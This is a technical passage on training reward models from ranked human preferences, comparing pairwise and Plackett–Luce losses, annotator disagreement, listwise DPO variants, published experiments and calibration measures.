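Engineers can tell careless ranking from a different error distribution by also collecting some separate pairwise comparisons. If errors are normally distributed, A ranks above C as often as it beats C in a separate comparison. If annotators order the lower ranks carelessly, A beats C in 80% of separate comparisons but ranks above C only 71% of the time. Annotators may also differ in how carefully they rank. *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (2018) extends Plackett–Luce so that some rankings can be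 more informative than others.

### Annotators who disagree

Engineers usually pool the judgements of many annotators and train the reward model without including who made each one in its input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and their momentary errors.

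If every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda counts over the whole population. This result assumes that the reward model can give each response any reward and that training includes a small penalty to keep the rewards finite.

This order can conflict with what most annotators prefer. Suppose 51% rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but 49% rank A last, while everyone ranks B first or second. With C's reward fixed at 0, full breaking gives A about 0.80 and B about 1.51, and the Plackett–Luce loss gives them about 0.30 and 1.27.

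| | A preferred to B | A preferred to C | B preferred to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| Pairwise loss | 33% | 69% | 82% |
| Plackett–Luce loss | 28% | 57% | 78% |

The rewards learned with the two losses predict that B beats A 67% and 72% of the time, but only 49% of annotators prefer B to A. No other loss could fix this while each response has a single reward. To match the annotators' preferences, B's reward would have to be far above C's, because everyone prefers B to C, but A's would have to be close to both, because about half of annotators prefer A to B and about half prefer A to C.

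The learned reward also depends partly on which responses engineers happened to include in the list. If annotators had seen only A and B, A would have come out ahead by 0.04. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51% pretend to prefer C to B and submit A, C, B, then A averages 1.02 wins, C 1.00 and B 0.98, so the pairwise loss puts A first. Under the Plackett–Luce loss, this tactic would backfire, because C would become everyone's second choice and come first, although the 51% like it least.

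Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to 80% of users by 1 unit and increases it for the other 20% by 10. The average benefit rises by 1.2, but only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions the grant, so its learned reward is 1.39 lower than that of the response that omits it. The learned reward correctly predicts the annotators' choices, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of average benefit.

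Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if the hidden context adds independent errors with the same distribution to every response, as in Thurstone's model, Bradley–Terry training does get this order right under mild conditions. Disagreement is a serious problem when it affects some responses more than others. Giving less weight to strong feelings also has advantages, since they note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

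### Whether the list changes the judgement

The analysis so far assumes that an annotator's opinion of a response does not depend on the other responses in the list. One reason to doubt this is the decoy effect, known from consumer research. When people choose between two options, adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them can make that one more attractive. If annotators behave this way, adding a poor copy of A to the list could raise A's position against B, and both losses would treat the rise as evidence of quality.

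Similar responses can distort learned rewards even if no annotator changes their mind. Suppose annotators are evenly split between A and B, and engineers add a close paraphrase of A. Half the annotators now rank both versions of A above B, and half rank both below, with the two versions in random order. The pairwise loss still gives all three responses the same reward. The Plackett–Luce loss puts B 0.25 below the others, because B is ranked first half the time but never second. Responses sampled from one language model often resemble each other, so this could happen quite often.

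Similarity can also distort rewards learned with the pairwise loss, because people find it easier to compare options that have a lot in common. If the copy of A contains an obvious mistake, 95% of annotators might prefer the original, while annotators still split evenly when comparing either version with B. Choice experiments have repeatedly found patterns of this kind. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss then predicts that A beats its copy only 79% of the time and beats B 66% of the time, instead of 95% and 50%.

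Annotators can also violate Plackett–Luce because of how they work through a list, even if they follow Bradley–Terry on every pair. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) argues for having judges compare three items two at a time, so that they are clear about their own preferences. A judge compares two random items, then compares the winner with the third. Suppose annotators find their favourite this way, and each comparison follows Bradley–Terry with strengths 4, 2 and 1 for items A, B and C. A then becomes the favourite 4.7 times as often as C, instead of 4 times as Plackett–Luce predicts.

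Two experiments described earlier suggest that the format changes judgements. HelpSteer2 annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally, and search-result judges agreed less on larger sets. Neither experiment isolates the effect of adding one more response to a list.

A clean test would have some randomly chosen annotators judge responses in pairs and others rank the same responses as a list. In *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974) tested Luce's axiom and his assumption about rankings by asking people to compare occupations in pairs or rank them by prestige. If annotators preferred one model response to another at different rates in the two formats, no loss function could make rewards learned from lists predict choices between separate pairs.

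### Models that allow for other behaviour

Mallows models start from a central ranking instead of strengths. The further a ranking is from the central one, the less probable it is. In the most common version, the distance is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order differently, and each such pair multiplies the probability by a constant φ between 0 and 1.

In a Mallows model with three responses, a central ranking of A, B, C and φ = 0.5, the responses have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of coming first, the same as in Plackett–Luce with strengths 4, 2 and 1. The two models differ only when B comes first. A is then 4 times as likely as C to come second under Plackett–Luce, but only twice as likely under Mallows, because A and C are neighbours once B is removed. Fitting either loss to the Mallows rankings gives reward gaps of about 0.6 between neighbouring responses.

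A Mallows model suits annotators who share one ranking and occasionally swap items in it, but it does not represent how much better one item is than another. It also has only one central ranking, so modeling a divided population still requires a mixture of several Mallows models. Some researchers have adapted Mallows models to train language models.

Gormley and Murphy model Irish voters as a mixture of blocs, with Benter's model in each bloc. The best fit had four blocs, each with its own level of support for every candidate, and a voter's age and satisfaction with the government helped predict their bloc. An annotation project could fit a similar model if it records who made each ranking and has enough rankings from each person.

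Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which assigns each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values. For each comparison, the model draws a reward for each response independently and predicts that the response with the higher reward is preferred.

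The second version can represent the 51/49 population exactly. It could give A a reward of 3 with probability 0.51 and 0 with probability 0.49, while B always gets 2 and C always gets 1. A then beats each of the others 51% of the time, and B always beats C. The wide spread in A's rewards also shows that A is the response people disagree about. But only the order of these rewards is meaningful, so the average of A's two rewards still doesn't measure its average benefit.

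Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input did not indicate which criterion applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired each with one safe and one harmful response. A cautious version of the method scored each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution, which penalises responses that one group of annotators would strongly reject.

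| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate reward values, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring. When the researchers used the average reward instead, the distributional models preferred the harmful response 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The distributions still revealed the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the mean-and-variance model, the responses explained 53% of the variation in rewards for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The experiment tested only reward models, so it does not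 show how a chatbot trained on these rewards would behave.

### Which loss to use when the model is wrong

The pairwise loss is the safer choice if engineers expect annotators to have similar preferences but don't know how their errors are distributed. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, show that rank breaking can still find the best item in this case. They consider independent and identically distributed errors, including normal, uniform and exponential ones, most of which violate Luce's axiom.

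The proof depends on the ratio of the better item's wins to the worse item's, in the list containing both where that ratio is smallest. The ratio is the same in every list if the errors are Gumbel but varies if they are normal. Even with normal errors, when two rewards differ by a small amount g, the better item wins at least about 1 + 4g/3 times as often as the other. The algorithm divides the items into small groups, has people judge each group many times, keeps the strongest item from each, and repeats the process with the items it kept. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it needs no more judgements than the best possible method.

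The guarantee is narrower than what RLHF needs. The algorithm chooses which items to show next and collects many judgements of the same items, whereas a typical preference dataset has one ranking per prompt. The algorithm also finds a near-best item without estimating the gaps between rewards, and the guarantee does not cover populations that disagree.

The Plackett–Luce loss has the advantage when engineers trust the first few choices but not the rest, because they can leave out the later factors. They could also add Benter's α_t and learn from the data how much to discount each rank. The pairwise loss can do something similar by comparing the top response with each of the others. But using only first choices relies more on Luce's axiom. With the normal errors in the earlier table, training on first choices alone would give odds of 4.9 to 1 for A over C instead of 4.1 to 1. Engineers therefore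 have to decide whether carelessly assigned lower ranks or the wrong error distribution is the greater risk.

When annotators disagree, choosing a loss amounts to choosing a voting rule. In the 51/49 population, both losses put B first if they use whole rankings. A loss that uses only first choices puts A first by 0.04, as a plurality vote would, and pushes C's reward as low as training allows. More data would not settle which result is right, because that depends on whether the language model should produce the response that a slim majority likes best or the one that nobody ranks last.

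## Training on the whole list instead

A listwise loss scores the annotator's ranking as a whole, so it never counts overlapping pairs as separate evidence. If annotators rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, this also makes the learned rewards somewhat more precise. But many of the distortions described so far come from the annotators or from how the responses were chosen and displayed, and changing the loss function does not remove them.

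### Learning to rank

Search engineers moved from pairs to lists in the 2000s. In 2005, Burges and colleagues at Microsoft introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores documents and learns from pairs of them. When document i should rank above document j, RankNet's loss is −log σ(r_i − r_j), the same as the pairwise loss for reward models.

Two years later, Cao and colleagues proposed ListNet, which starts from human relevance scores. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives a target probability q_i for each document. It turns the model's own scores into probabilities p_i in the same way, and the loss is

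loss = −Σ q_i log p_i

Cao and colleagues reported better search results than with RankNet and two other pairwise methods.

The ListNet loss is smallest when the gaps between the model's scores match those between the human scores. A ranking has no scores, so engineers would have to invent some, and their choice would affect the reward gaps. Suppose they give 2 points to the top response, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. If annotators follow Plackett–Luce with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for responses A, B and C, ListNet learns gaps of 0.38 between A and B and 0.42 between B and C, instead of 0.69 for both. Widening the point gaps brings the learned gaps closer to 0.69, but only because the target then depends almost entirely on the first choice.

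ListMLE, from Xia and colleagues in 2008, needs no invented scores. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes, it is the negative Plackett–Luce log-likelihood of the complete ranking. With the responses numbered in the annotator's order,

loss = Σ [ log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_(i+1)) + … + e^(r_K)) − r_i ]

where i runs from 1 to K − 1. Xia and colleagues reported that it ranked search results better than ListNet.

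LambdaRank, which Burges and two co-authors published in 2006, keeps the pairs but weights them. If document i should rank above j, training pushes their scores apart with a force of

σ(r_j − r_i) × |ΔNDCG|

where ΔNDCG is the change in NDCG if the two documents swapped places in the model's current order. Swaps near the top change NDCG most, so LambdaRank concentrates on the top of the page. Its inventors reported better web rankings than RankNet's.

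These weights can bias rewards learned from annotators' rankings, because ΔNDCG is also larger when the two documents' labels differ more. If engineers use the ranks as labels, the pair made up of the best and worst responses gets a large weight, which exaggerates gaps for the same reason that best-against-worst selection does. In the running example, giving best-against-worst pairs twice the weight of neighbouring pairs changes the odds from 2, 4 and 2 to 2.2, 4.8 and 2.1.

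Search researchers evaluated all these methods by how well they ordered the results, especially near the top, so their findings are little help in judging whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

### Gradients for a list of three

The slope of a loss shows how strongly one ranking moves each reward. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C. Under the pairwise loss, the upward push on each reward is

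A: σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_C − r_A)

B: σ(r_C − r_B) − σ(r_B − r_A)

C: −σ(r_C − r_A) − σ(r_C − r_B)

The Plackett–Luce loss has one term for choosing A from all three and another for choosing B over C. If p_A, p_B and p_C are the model's probabilities for the first choice, the pushes are

A: 1 − p_A

B: σ(r_C − r_B) − p_B

C: −p_C − σ(r_C − r_B)

The comparison of B with C has the same effect in both losses, but the comparisons involving A differ. B contributes s_B/(s_A + s_B) to the push on A's reward under the pairwise loss, but only s_B/(s_A + s_B + s_C) under Plackett–Luce, because Plackett–Luce treats ranking A above both B and C as a single choice.

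When all the rewards are equal, every comparison in the pairwise loss has a force of 1/2. Under Plackett–Luce, A's two comparisons have a force of 1/3 each, while the comparison of B with C still has 1/2. The difference grows with the length of the list. Among nine equal responses, the top response's comparisons have a force of 1/9 each, while the comparison between the last two still has 1/2. Careless ordering of the lower ranks therefore does more damage under Plackett–Luce.

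| Current rewards of A, B, C | Annotator's ranking | Loss | Push on first | Push on second | Push on third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | A, B, C | Pairwise | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0 | A, B, C | Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| 1.39, 0.69, 0 | A, B, C | Pairwise | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 1.39, 0.69, 0 | A, B, C | Plackett–Luce | +0.43 | +0.05 | −0.48 |
| 1.39, 0.69, 0 | C, B, A | Pairwise | +1.47 | 0 | −1.47 |
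| 1.39, 0.69, 0 | C, B, A | Plackett–Luce | +0.86 | +0.38 | −1.24 |

The pairwise loss does not move B in these examples because B's reward is halfway between the other two.

Annotators' mistakes also affect the two losses differently. Suppose an annotator ranking nine responses accidentally puts first the one that the model scores far below the rest. Under the pairwise loss, each of that response's eight pairs pushes its score up with a force of almost 1, for a total of nearly 8. Under Plackett–Luce, only one of the annotator's choices is surprising, so the push is at most 1.

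If the annotator instead ranks last a response that the model scores far above the rest, both losses push it down by nearly 8. Under Plackett–Luce, this is because the annotator passed it over eight times. For comparison, when nine responses have equal rewards, the upward pushes total 10 under the pairwise loss and 3 under Plackett–Luce. Relative to an ordinary update, Plackett–Luce therefore makes a smaller correction than the pairwise loss when a low-scoring response is ranked first, and a much larger one when a high-scoring response is ranked last.

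### Absolute rewards

In every row of the table, the three pushes add up to zero. Training on a ranking moves rewards relative to each other but doesn't push all of them up or down together, so listwise models don't learn an absolute reward scale.

Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the Plackett–Luce probability of any ranking, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each factor by e^c. For example, rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C give the order A, B, C a probability of 0.381, and so do rewards of 101.39, 100.69 and 100. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also notes this invariance.

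If "scale" means the size of the gaps between rewards, both the pairwise and whole-list losses determine it, since a gap of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1 in either model. Neither loss determines where zero is, so the rewards don't show whether a response is good in itself or whether a reward of 2 means the same thing for two different prompts.

DPO depends on this invariance. It expresses the reward of a response y as

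r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and β controls how far training may move from it. Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, show that it cancels at every stage of Plackett–Luce, as it does in ordinary DPO. If the Plackett–Luce loss did depend on absolute rewards, this listwise form of DPO would not work.

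### Listwise losses for language models

Berkeley researchers used whole rankings to train the reward model for Starling, a chatbot they released in 2023. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt in their Nectar dataset, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings with the K-wise loss of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which is the negative Plackett–Luce log-likelihood.

Other methods train the language model directly. The Plackett–Luce form of DPO puts DPO's reward into the ListMLE formula. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it to train models on ranked captions. PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) applies the same likelihood to the language model's average log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds ordinary training on the top response. LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization) weights each pair by its effect on a ranking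 metric, a method that *Follow the Winners* (2026) traces to LambdaRank. Like LambdaRank, LiPO therefore emphasizes the top of the list and tends to exaggerate gaps when the labels are noisy.

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) generalises the approach with ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), which can turn many models of choice into a loss for a single favourite or a top-k list. With Plackett–Luce, RCPO keeps the factors for the annotator's first k choices and drops the rest.

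Tang and Feng also try a Mallows model, in which only the order of the rewards matters. The better of two responses wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), no matter how much better it is. To make training possible, they replace the abrupt change in this probability at equal rewards with a smooth curve. They suggest that relying on order makes the method robust to noise.

Wu and colleagues instead modify the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for unreliable rankings:

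robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss for the annotator's ranking + ρ × loss for the worst possible ranking

The worst ranking lists the responses from lowest to highest current reward, so the algorithm can find it by sorting instead of trying every order. The second term discourages wide gaps between rewards, which would produce a large loss if the ranking were wrong.

This protection adds its own bias. With two responses, if annotators prefer the better one with probability p, a reward model trained with the robust loss learns a probability of p(1 − ρ) or one half, whichever is larger. At ρ = 0.1, a true preference of 67% becomes 60%, and any preference below 55.6% disappears because the two responses get equal rewards.

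Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, take another approach, called f-RPO. They compare responses in the role of winner with responses in the role of loser, and train the language model to separate the two groups. In one version, the loss for a ranking is

loss = Σ u_i × [ e^(−r_i) + Σ v_ij × r_j ]

where i runs over all ranks but the last and j over the ranks below i. The weights u_i are larger for higher ranks, and v_ij is larger when j is further below i.

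This loss does change when a constant is added to every reward, so it determines a zero point. In the ideal solution, a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often such a response is the winner to how often it is the loser, with both frequencies weighted. Zero therefore depends on which other responses were in the pool and is not an absolute standard of quality. The version for two responses has the same property, so longer lists don't cause it. The theory also assumes that fixed utilities determine each ranking without error. It guarantees that better responses never get lower rewards, but not that the rewards predict how often annotators disagree.

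### Head-to-head comparisons

Published comparisons of pairwise and listwise losses disagree about which works better, and most change something besides the loss. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) come closest to varying only the loss. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, ranked three, four or five pictures of the scene by how much progress they showed. In each round, the reward model received four new rankings and learned from them with either the Plackett–Luce loss or full breaking. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after training, averaged over five runs, with Plackett–Luce first and full breaking second.

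| Task | 3 images | 4 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 |
| Close door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 |
| Press button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 |

Full breaking did better in six of the nine settings, and its average success rate was 54%, compared with 52% for Plackett–Luce. The largest difference, for pressing the button with five images, favoured Plackett–Luce, but its p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.405 after correction for multiple tests. This result is weak evidence for keeping the whole ranking, although Katkuri and colleagues cautiously treat it as support. Some averages had standard errors of about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a large advantage for either loss. The rankings used with the two losses also differed, because each robot generated its own images as it trained.

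Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) report in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that rank breaking works better in practice than the full Plackett–Luce method. Their algorithm chooses which responses an annotator ranks next, favouring sets whose rewards are uncertain. They measure the reward lost by following the learned model instead of choosing the best response. For both methods, the main term of their upper bound on this loss is proportional to d/√(KT), where d is the number of features, K the length of every list and T the number of rankings. Longer lists therefore help, whereas earlier bounds got worse as lists grew. A second term, which shrinks faster as T grows, is K⁴ times as large for Plackett–Luce as for rank breaking.

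They tested both versions on simulated annotators who followed the Plackett–Luce model, with 100 prompts, 100 possible responses and lists of up to five responses. The table gives the average shortfall after 200 rankings, over 20 runs.

| How the algorithm chose responses | Plackett–Luce | Rank breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain set | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Five at random | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Current favourite and one at random | 0.14 | 0.13 |

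The last row uses only two responses at a time, where the two losses are identical, so a difference of 0.01 is probably noise. The clearer difference in the first row may have little to do with the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute the Plackett–Luce version's worse result to errors in approximating an average over possible rankings, which it needs to choose the most uncertain set. Rank breaking also updates its estimate ten times for each ranking of five responses, compared with five times for Plackett–Luce. They reported only the rank-breaking version in their experiments on real prompts, so those results can't be used to compare the two losses.

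Haldar and colleagues found a small advantage to training on the whole list. Five language models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. They then trained language models with either ordinary DPO, which uses pairs, or its Plackett–Luce form, which uses the whole list, and measured how closely each trained model's ranking matched the target, using a correlation from −1 to 1. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.113 with Plackett–Luce and 0.100 with pairs. On two other models, it was 0.047 compared with 0.042, and 0.453 compared with 0.448.

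Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but a ranking of five responses contains ten pairs. If each step used the same number of examples, pairwise training covered far fewer rankings. The team also kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbouring scores, so the test provides little evidence about close preferences. They ordered responses by the trained model's average log-probability, which is not the reward that DPO fits. By the same measure, f-RPO scored up to 0.165 on the smallest model, a larger gain than replacing pairs with Plackett–Luce gave.

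Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's lists of four responses and measured agreement with held-out rankings using Kendall's τ, another correlation from −1 to 1. "Moved to top" means they moved a lower-ranked response to first place in every training ranking.

| Model and training labels | Pairwise DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
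| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, moved to top | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, moved to top | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With clean labels, the smaller model did slightly better with pairs and the larger one with lists. Plackett–Luce had a clear advantage when the top response was wrong, which fits its lower sensitivity to a bad response in first place. But the pairwise method compared a chosen response with a rejected one, and the response wrongly moved to the top was probably always the chosen one. A list of four still has at least three of its six pairs in the right order, and full breaking would have kept those pairs too. The choice of pairs may explain much of the difference. The robust loss helped at ρ = 0.05 but not at 0.10, so engineers would have to tune it.

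Longer lists were not always better. In a separate experiment, the language model generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust correction, lists of four raised the average reward more than pairs did for the smaller model (262 versus 253), but less for the larger one (467 versus 482).

Tang and Feng's results depend on the metric. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses ranked by a reward model and compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.

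| Training loss | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Plackett–Luce, best response | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Plackett–Luce beat DPO by about 8 percentage points before adjusting for length and by almost nothing afterward, so longer answers may explain the gain. The Mallows loss achieved a similar gain using only pairs, which suggests lists were not essential. Asking for the top two responses instead of the best one helped the Mallows loss but not Plackett–Luce.

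In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues had a simulated person either rank several robot movements or choose the best one. Their method learned the reward much faster from full rankings, and ranking three movements worked about as well as choosing the best of five. That similarity is unsurprising, since three items can be ranked in six ways and a choice from five has five possible answers. The experiment supports collecting full rankings, but doesn't show that a listwise loss uses them better than full breaking.

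### Nearly certain preferences

Both losses are fragile when one response almost always beats another. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how an error in one predicted preference affects others. In its example, response i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, i should therefore beat j 67% of the time.

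Suppose two reward models learn slightly different values for the first preference, 98.01% and 99.99%. The first model then predicts that i beats j 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper gives about 96% for the second model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) When probabilities are this close to 100%, a difference of about 2 percentage points corresponds to a difference of more than 5 in the reward gap.

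This is most dangerous when the training data has no direct comparison between i and j. Best-against-worst pairs can leave out that comparison if i and j are both usually paired with a much weaker response. A complete ranking includes the order of i and j, and full breaking, which uses every pair in the ranking, keeps it.

Given the same rewards, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry predict the same probability that response i beats response j, so switching the loss from Bradley–Terry to Plackett–Luce does not make that prediction less sensitive to errors in the rewards. Katkuri and colleagues cite Xu and Kankanhalli as proving that Plackett–Luce is strictly less sensitive, but that result concerns the probabilities of rankings of more than two responses.

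### What whole-list training leaves unsolved

The clearest practical benefit of Plackett–Luce is that it handles top-k lists without rules about which pairs to keep. Engineers only have to leave the unranked responses in the denominators of the factors they keep. However, the loss can't correct the distortion that engineers introduce by shortening a list according to its ranks. If they keep only the best and worst responses, for example, Plackett–Luce becomes Bradley–Terry and exaggerates the gaps just as much.

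Display order also distorts the rewards learned with both losses. Suppose annotators add a bonus of 1 to the reward of whichever response appears at the top of the screen, and the software randomises the order. In the running example, both losses give reward gaps of about 0.60 instead of 0.69. Fitting a bonus for each screen position corrects this with either loss. Under Plackett–Luce, engineers would add each response's position bonus to its reward in every factor.

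Ordinary Plackett–Luce gives ties no probability, so engineers whose data contains ties have to choose an order for the tied responses or change the model. *Mult-DPO* (2026) allows several responses to share a level by adding up the probabilities of all the consistent orders, as ROlogit does. Eight tied responses have 40,320 possible orders, so *Mult-DPO* trains on a simpler approximation. Like ROlogit, it treats tied responses as having an unknown order, which is wrong when they are equally good.

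A ranking doesn't show whether any response in the list was good. If all nine answers to a mathematics question are wrong, both losses still raise the reward of the annotator's favourite relative to the others, just as they would for a correct answer. Engineers need a separate judgement to detect this, such as the option in HelpSteer3 to reject both responses as invalid.

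## Whether the learned rewards are calibrated

Engineers can use held-out judgements to test the model's predicted probabilities, whichever loss they trained it with. The result depends partly on whose judgements they use and how they collect them.

### How to measure calibration

A reliability curve compares predictions with observed frequencies. Engineers turn each reward gap into a probability with the logistic function and sort the test pairs into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, they plot the average prediction against the share of annotators' choices that went the predicted way. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

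ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, n the total number of pairs, p_b the average prediction in the bin and f_b the observed frequency.

Preference files usually list the winner first, which spoils this calculation. Suppose a model always gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The listed winner then has a probability of 0.7 in 70% of the pairs and 0.3 in the rest. Because the first response always wins, both bins have an observed frequency of 100%, and a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of 0.42. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, avoids this by entering every pair in both orders with opposite labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so its reliability diagrams cover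 only half the probability range.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives every response the same reward predicts 0.5 for every pair, which is exactly right on average when each pair appears in both orders. Log loss penalises both this model and overconfident ones. The table uses the running example, with true strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and assumes many fresh judgements of each pair.

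| Rewards | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 71% | 0 | 0.591 |
| True, plus 100 each | 71% | 0 | 0.591 |
| Doubled | 71% | 0.136 | 0.662 |
| Halved | 71% | 0.098 | 0.615 |
| All equal | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |

Adding 100 to every reward changes none of these measures, so calibration applies to reward gaps, not single rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a system must add a separate calibration step if it needs the probability that one response is correct, for example to decide whether to show that response.

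Pooling different kinds of prompt can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model always gives its preferred response a 70% chance of being chosen, and annotators choose that response 80% of the time on coding prompts and 60% of the time on requests for advice. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall calibration curve looks perfect. Separate curves for each kind would show the errors, but they need more data. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the observed rate in a bin of 100 independent comparisons with predictions near 0.5 differs from the predicted rate by about 0.04 on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute values of these differences, so they don't cancel across bins.

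Overlapping pairs make the noise worse, so engineers should resample whole prompts. They draw prompts at random with replacement, keep every pair from each prompt drawn, recompute the measure, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the error bar. With 28 rankings of nine equally good responses, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, but resampling individual pairs would give only about 1.6.

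Calibration is harder to measure for whole rankings than for pairs. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so nearly every predicted probability is close to zero, and so is the expected calibration error (ECE), even for a bad model. Thies and colleagues recommend checking pairs first and moving on to longer rankings only if the ECE for pairs is acceptable. They treat an ECE above 0.1 as clear evidence of poor calibration.

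### Ratings, rankings and fresh comparisons

The easiest way to test calibration is on pairs taken from held-out rankings. One annotator's ranking can't contain a cycle, so these pairs can't be used to check whether the same person would contradict the order when judging each pair separately. They also include any bias that ranking introduces. The careless annotators in an earlier example put A above C in 71% of rankings but preferred A to C in 80% of separate comparisons. A model that predicts 71% would pass a test on pairs taken from rankings but fail one on new, separate comparisons.

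Asking annotators for ratings instead of comparisons can change their apparent preferences a great deal. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item. The researchers inferred a preference from each pair of ratings and checked it against the direct comparison.

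According to the paper's introduction, the two disagreed in 58% of cases with human annotators and 59.4% of cases with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator. The paper's tables reverse these figures, with 59.4% for humans.

| Ratings and direct comparison | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one gave a tie | 45.0% |
| Favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

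Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involves ties, and reversals are much rarer. Different people also disagree when they use the same format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparison against the majority of three others, the two agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a majority is less noisy than a single worker, but much of the 58% disagreement between the two formats may be ordinary disagreement between people.

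The feedback format still seemed to matter in a later test. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, a difference too small to mean much with 553 test instructions.

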